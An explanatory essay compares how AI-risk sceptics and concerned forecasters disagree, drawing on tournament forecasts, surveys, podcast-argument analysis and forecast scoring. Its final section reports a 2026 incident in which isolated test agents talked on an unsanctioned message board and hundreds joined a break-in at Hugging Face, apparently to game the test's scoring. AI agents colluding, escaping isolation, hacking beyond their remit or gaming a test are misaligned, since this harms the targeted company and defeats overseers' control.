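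The concerned group's 25% in the top row is the same as its original estimate, because its members disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Some thought it would show dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would be reassured that evaluators could catch the problem and that people had survived the discovery.

The groups were similarly split on explosive growth. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the sceptics' was 2%. When asked how such growth would affect the risk, ten of the 22 participants said it would be higher, eight said lower, and four saw no effect. Some thought the growth would prove that people could control very powerful AI, and others that such AI had arrived. Whichever group turns out to be right about growth, its members will still disagree about whether to be more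 worried.

These conditional forecasts are rough. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of them. They answered the question about METR twice, with almost identical wording, and the concerned group's median chance was 40% when they had ten minutes and 25% when they had an hour. On the question about deadly AI incidents, the group's median for the risk afterwards was 37% in the quick version, which would make such incidents a reason for more worry, but 17% in the slow version, which would make them a reason for less.

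### The same dangers on different calendars

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, though people often assume they disagree about this. The median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to take a very long time, as they have with self-driving cars. They also thought robots would lag behind software, and they saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned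 group's 4%.

Over a thousand years the difference nearly disappears. The organisers defined a wide set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, or a collapse in people's ratings of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
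| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than their total because each is a separate median.)

This agreement is limited because the list mixes extinction with widespread misery, and the groups remained far apart on extinction. The concerned group's median probability of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. Many participants also pointed out that no one has a record of forecasting the year 3000. The comparison does show that the sceptics weren't simply complacent about AI. Several regarded their own estimates as worryingly high, and one said he considered a 1% risk high.

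### Theory against precedent

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group tended to start from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system first.

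Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suspected the concerned group of special pleading unless it also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects. Another replied that the group had little choice but to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen.

The first reader accepted this but thought it didn't help, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong no matter why people need them. He added that if an argument fails to raise the estimates of a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records even to 1 or 2%, that is strong evidence against the argument. This is less convincing because many of the sceptics said that only demonstrations would change their minds, so they would probably have kept their estimates whether the argument was good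 or bad.

Personality may also help explain the disagreement. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, and some early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. The institute wants to study such traits but has not yet done so.

### Do larger samples tell the same story?

Twenty-two people are too few to represent a profession. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics. He asked how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and how well they knew technical terms.

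Respondents fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and wanted AI that surpasses the best human scientists to arrive sooner. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop its own drives. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and those who knew AI safety terms like this tended to be more worried. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

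Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. His data fit that, but they fit the reverse explanation equally well, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which had also funded the survey. Because they are both worried and well read, they would strengthen the correlation. The correlation is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated (a coefficient of −0.23, squared).

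Field had his respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that any of the texts had an effect. A five-minute excerpt may be too short to change many minds, but the sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain instrumental convergence, and remained sceptics. Ignorance may explain why some AI researchers have never thought about extinction, but it doesn't explain the disagreement between the best-informed sceptics and worriers.

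About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only 87 reached the last third of the survey. He asked how much respondents agreed with statements and did not ask for probabilities, so his two clusters don't show whether risk estimates differ tenfold or a hundredfold.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse transcripts of 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, from 2018 to March 2026. The models broke down what guests said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value, and filled in premises that speakers had left unstated.

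They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and looked for where the two were incompatible. The table compares the topics people discussed with their root disagreements, which exclude any dispute that would disappear if the speakers settled another one.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
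|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the present or past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the rest of the gap. The disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with time to develop countermeasures, as has happened with other technologies. Yampolskiy thinks a system that modifies itself can't be kept safe indefinitely, and that countermeasures are useless against a disaster nobody survives.

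Koçak and colleagues point out that this agrees with the 2023 project's finding, reached by a completely different method, that the two sides mostly share their values and differ about how the world works. That should make the dispute easier to resolve, since evidence can test causal claims. But no experiment can safely test the claim that a superintelligent system would escape human control.

The method has its own weaknesses. One interviewer chose all the guests, and people on a podcast don't set out their full reasoning. Two human reviewers found almost no errors in a sample of 200 extracted arguments, but the models also identified which premises clashed and classified each clash, which takes more judgement. The method also pairs guests across eight years, so an optimist from 2018 and a pessimist from 2026 may make different forecasts simply because the pessimist had seen eight more years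 of progress.

### Can a track record show who is right?

Forecasters' track records might settle the disagreement if argument doesn't. Superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions, which stayed open for an average of 214 days in one large project. A question about 2100 stays open about a hundred times as long. Some evidence suggests that experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on certain subjects, but they were much less accurate over that period than over two years or less.

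The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts in 2025 and found that participants had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The superforecasters' mistakes about the near future are only weak evidence that their 0.38% for extinction is too low as well. The most and least worried participants gave similar answers on 45 shorter-range indicators, so a mistake that both groups made does little to show which of them is right about extinction.

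The sceptics' estimate in the 2023 project also depended very little on AI being slow to arrive. They already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and raising that to 100% would increase their estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13% if nothing else changed. Rapid progress casts more doubt on their date of 2450 for AI to displace humans. If it persuaded them that everything they expected between 2100 and 2200 would happen a century earlier, their probability of a bad outcome by 2100 would rise from 7.6% to about 20%. Fast progress should therefore worry the sceptics more than it has, but mainly about outcomes short of extinction.

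Narayanan and Kapoor have a more general objection to relying on track records. They show that a forecaster can badly overestimate rare events and hardly lose any points. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), and lower is better. An invented comparison shows how forgiving it is:

- One forecaster gives 1% to events whose true probability is 1 in 10,000, an overestimate by a factor of 100. Her average penalty for the mistake is (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001.
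- Another gives 60% to events whose true probability is 70%. His average penalty is (0.6 − 0.7)², or 0.01.

A hundredfold error about rare events worsens a forecaster's score a hundredth as much as a ten-percentage-point error about ordinary ones, so someone could rank first while exaggerating every small risk.

The average penalty is just as tiny for the opposite mistake, giving 1 in 10,000 to events that happen one time in a hundred, so a good record doesn't support the superforecasters' low figures any more than it supports high ones. A logarithmic score penalizes both mistakes more heavily. Even so, a 1% forecast would look clearly too high only after about 300 independent questions without an event, and forecasters rarely get that many comparable questions about unlikely disasters.

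Narayanan and Kapoor also expect selection to raise estimates, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. A reader of the 2023 results argued that motives matter too, since AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses nothing by raising her estimate to 2%.

These are good reasons to distrust an average of AI researchers' opinions, but they don't show how large the bias is. Selection may also bias superforecasters in the opposite direction. They earned their status on short-term questions, where predicting little change is usually right, and that habit might lead them to underestimate the chance of a real break with the past. One reader of the tournament's results noticed that some of the best performers in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, including the Samotsvety team and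 the Metaculus community, gave higher figures for AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he was inclined to notice the pattern because his own estimate was high.

### Learning from smaller harms

Forecasts of AI killing a tenth of humanity, such as those from LEAP and the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, are almost as hard to score as forecasts of extinction. Smaller harms happen more often and leave survivors who can record them, so forecasts of those harms can be publicly checked.

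In the 2023 project, sceptics gave a 0.25% chance to AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 5%. If this happened, it would favour the concerned group's view by a factor of 20. Reaching 2030 without it would be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view, favouring it by a factor of 1.05 (0.9975/0.95).

Even then, the evidence would be about AI's ability to kill many people. The probability that such a disaster leads to extinction has to be estimated separately, like the 1 in 10,000 chance that a laboratory pandemic would end humanity. The sceptics' forecast conditional on two such disasters was still only 1.3%.

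### What the incidents of 2026 should change

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To METR, the attack seemed mainly a way to find out how the test was scored. Axios reported that OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks.

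The sceptics had asked for real demonstrations instead of theory, and this break-in looks like one. But it doesn't answer the project's best question, which requires a finding that AI outside the laboratory can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The question about disabling a system after it seeks power comes closer. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking without being told to and trying to get around a developer's restrictions. Containing the agents and pausing some training may or may not count as trying to "disable or destroy" a system. If they do, the concerned group made the better forecast, giving the event a 30% chance, six times the sceptics' 5%.

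By their own 2023 answers, though, the sceptics should then raise their estimate of existential catastrophe only from about 0.1% to 0.2%, and the concerned group should raise theirs from 25% to 30%. The difference between the groups would grow from about 25 percentage points to about 30, while the ratio would shrink from 250 to 150. Whether the incident had narrowed the gap would therefore depend on which measure was used.

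Both sides can also fit the incident into what they already believed. A concerned reader can say that hundreds of agents working together on something nobody had approved is what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. A sceptic can answer that the agents were in a hacking test, that they were after the scoring system, not power over anyone, and that people noticed and stopped them. One sceptic had said in 2023 that finding dangerous abilities would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards, which is a reason to expect less risk later. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated that someone who expects AI to be dangerous will picture an alarming version of an event, while someone who doesn't will picture a technicality.

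We have little evidence so far about whether estimates have moved. LEAP's ninth wave closed on 10 June, a month before the attack, and the latest AI Impacts survey is from December 2024. Hinton and Hubinger gave their figures in September, but we can't tell from one figure each whether they changed their minds. We also can't assume that the 2023 participants would react as they predicted, because the forecasts about engineered disease suggest that people may overestimate how much a new AI capability will change their estimates.
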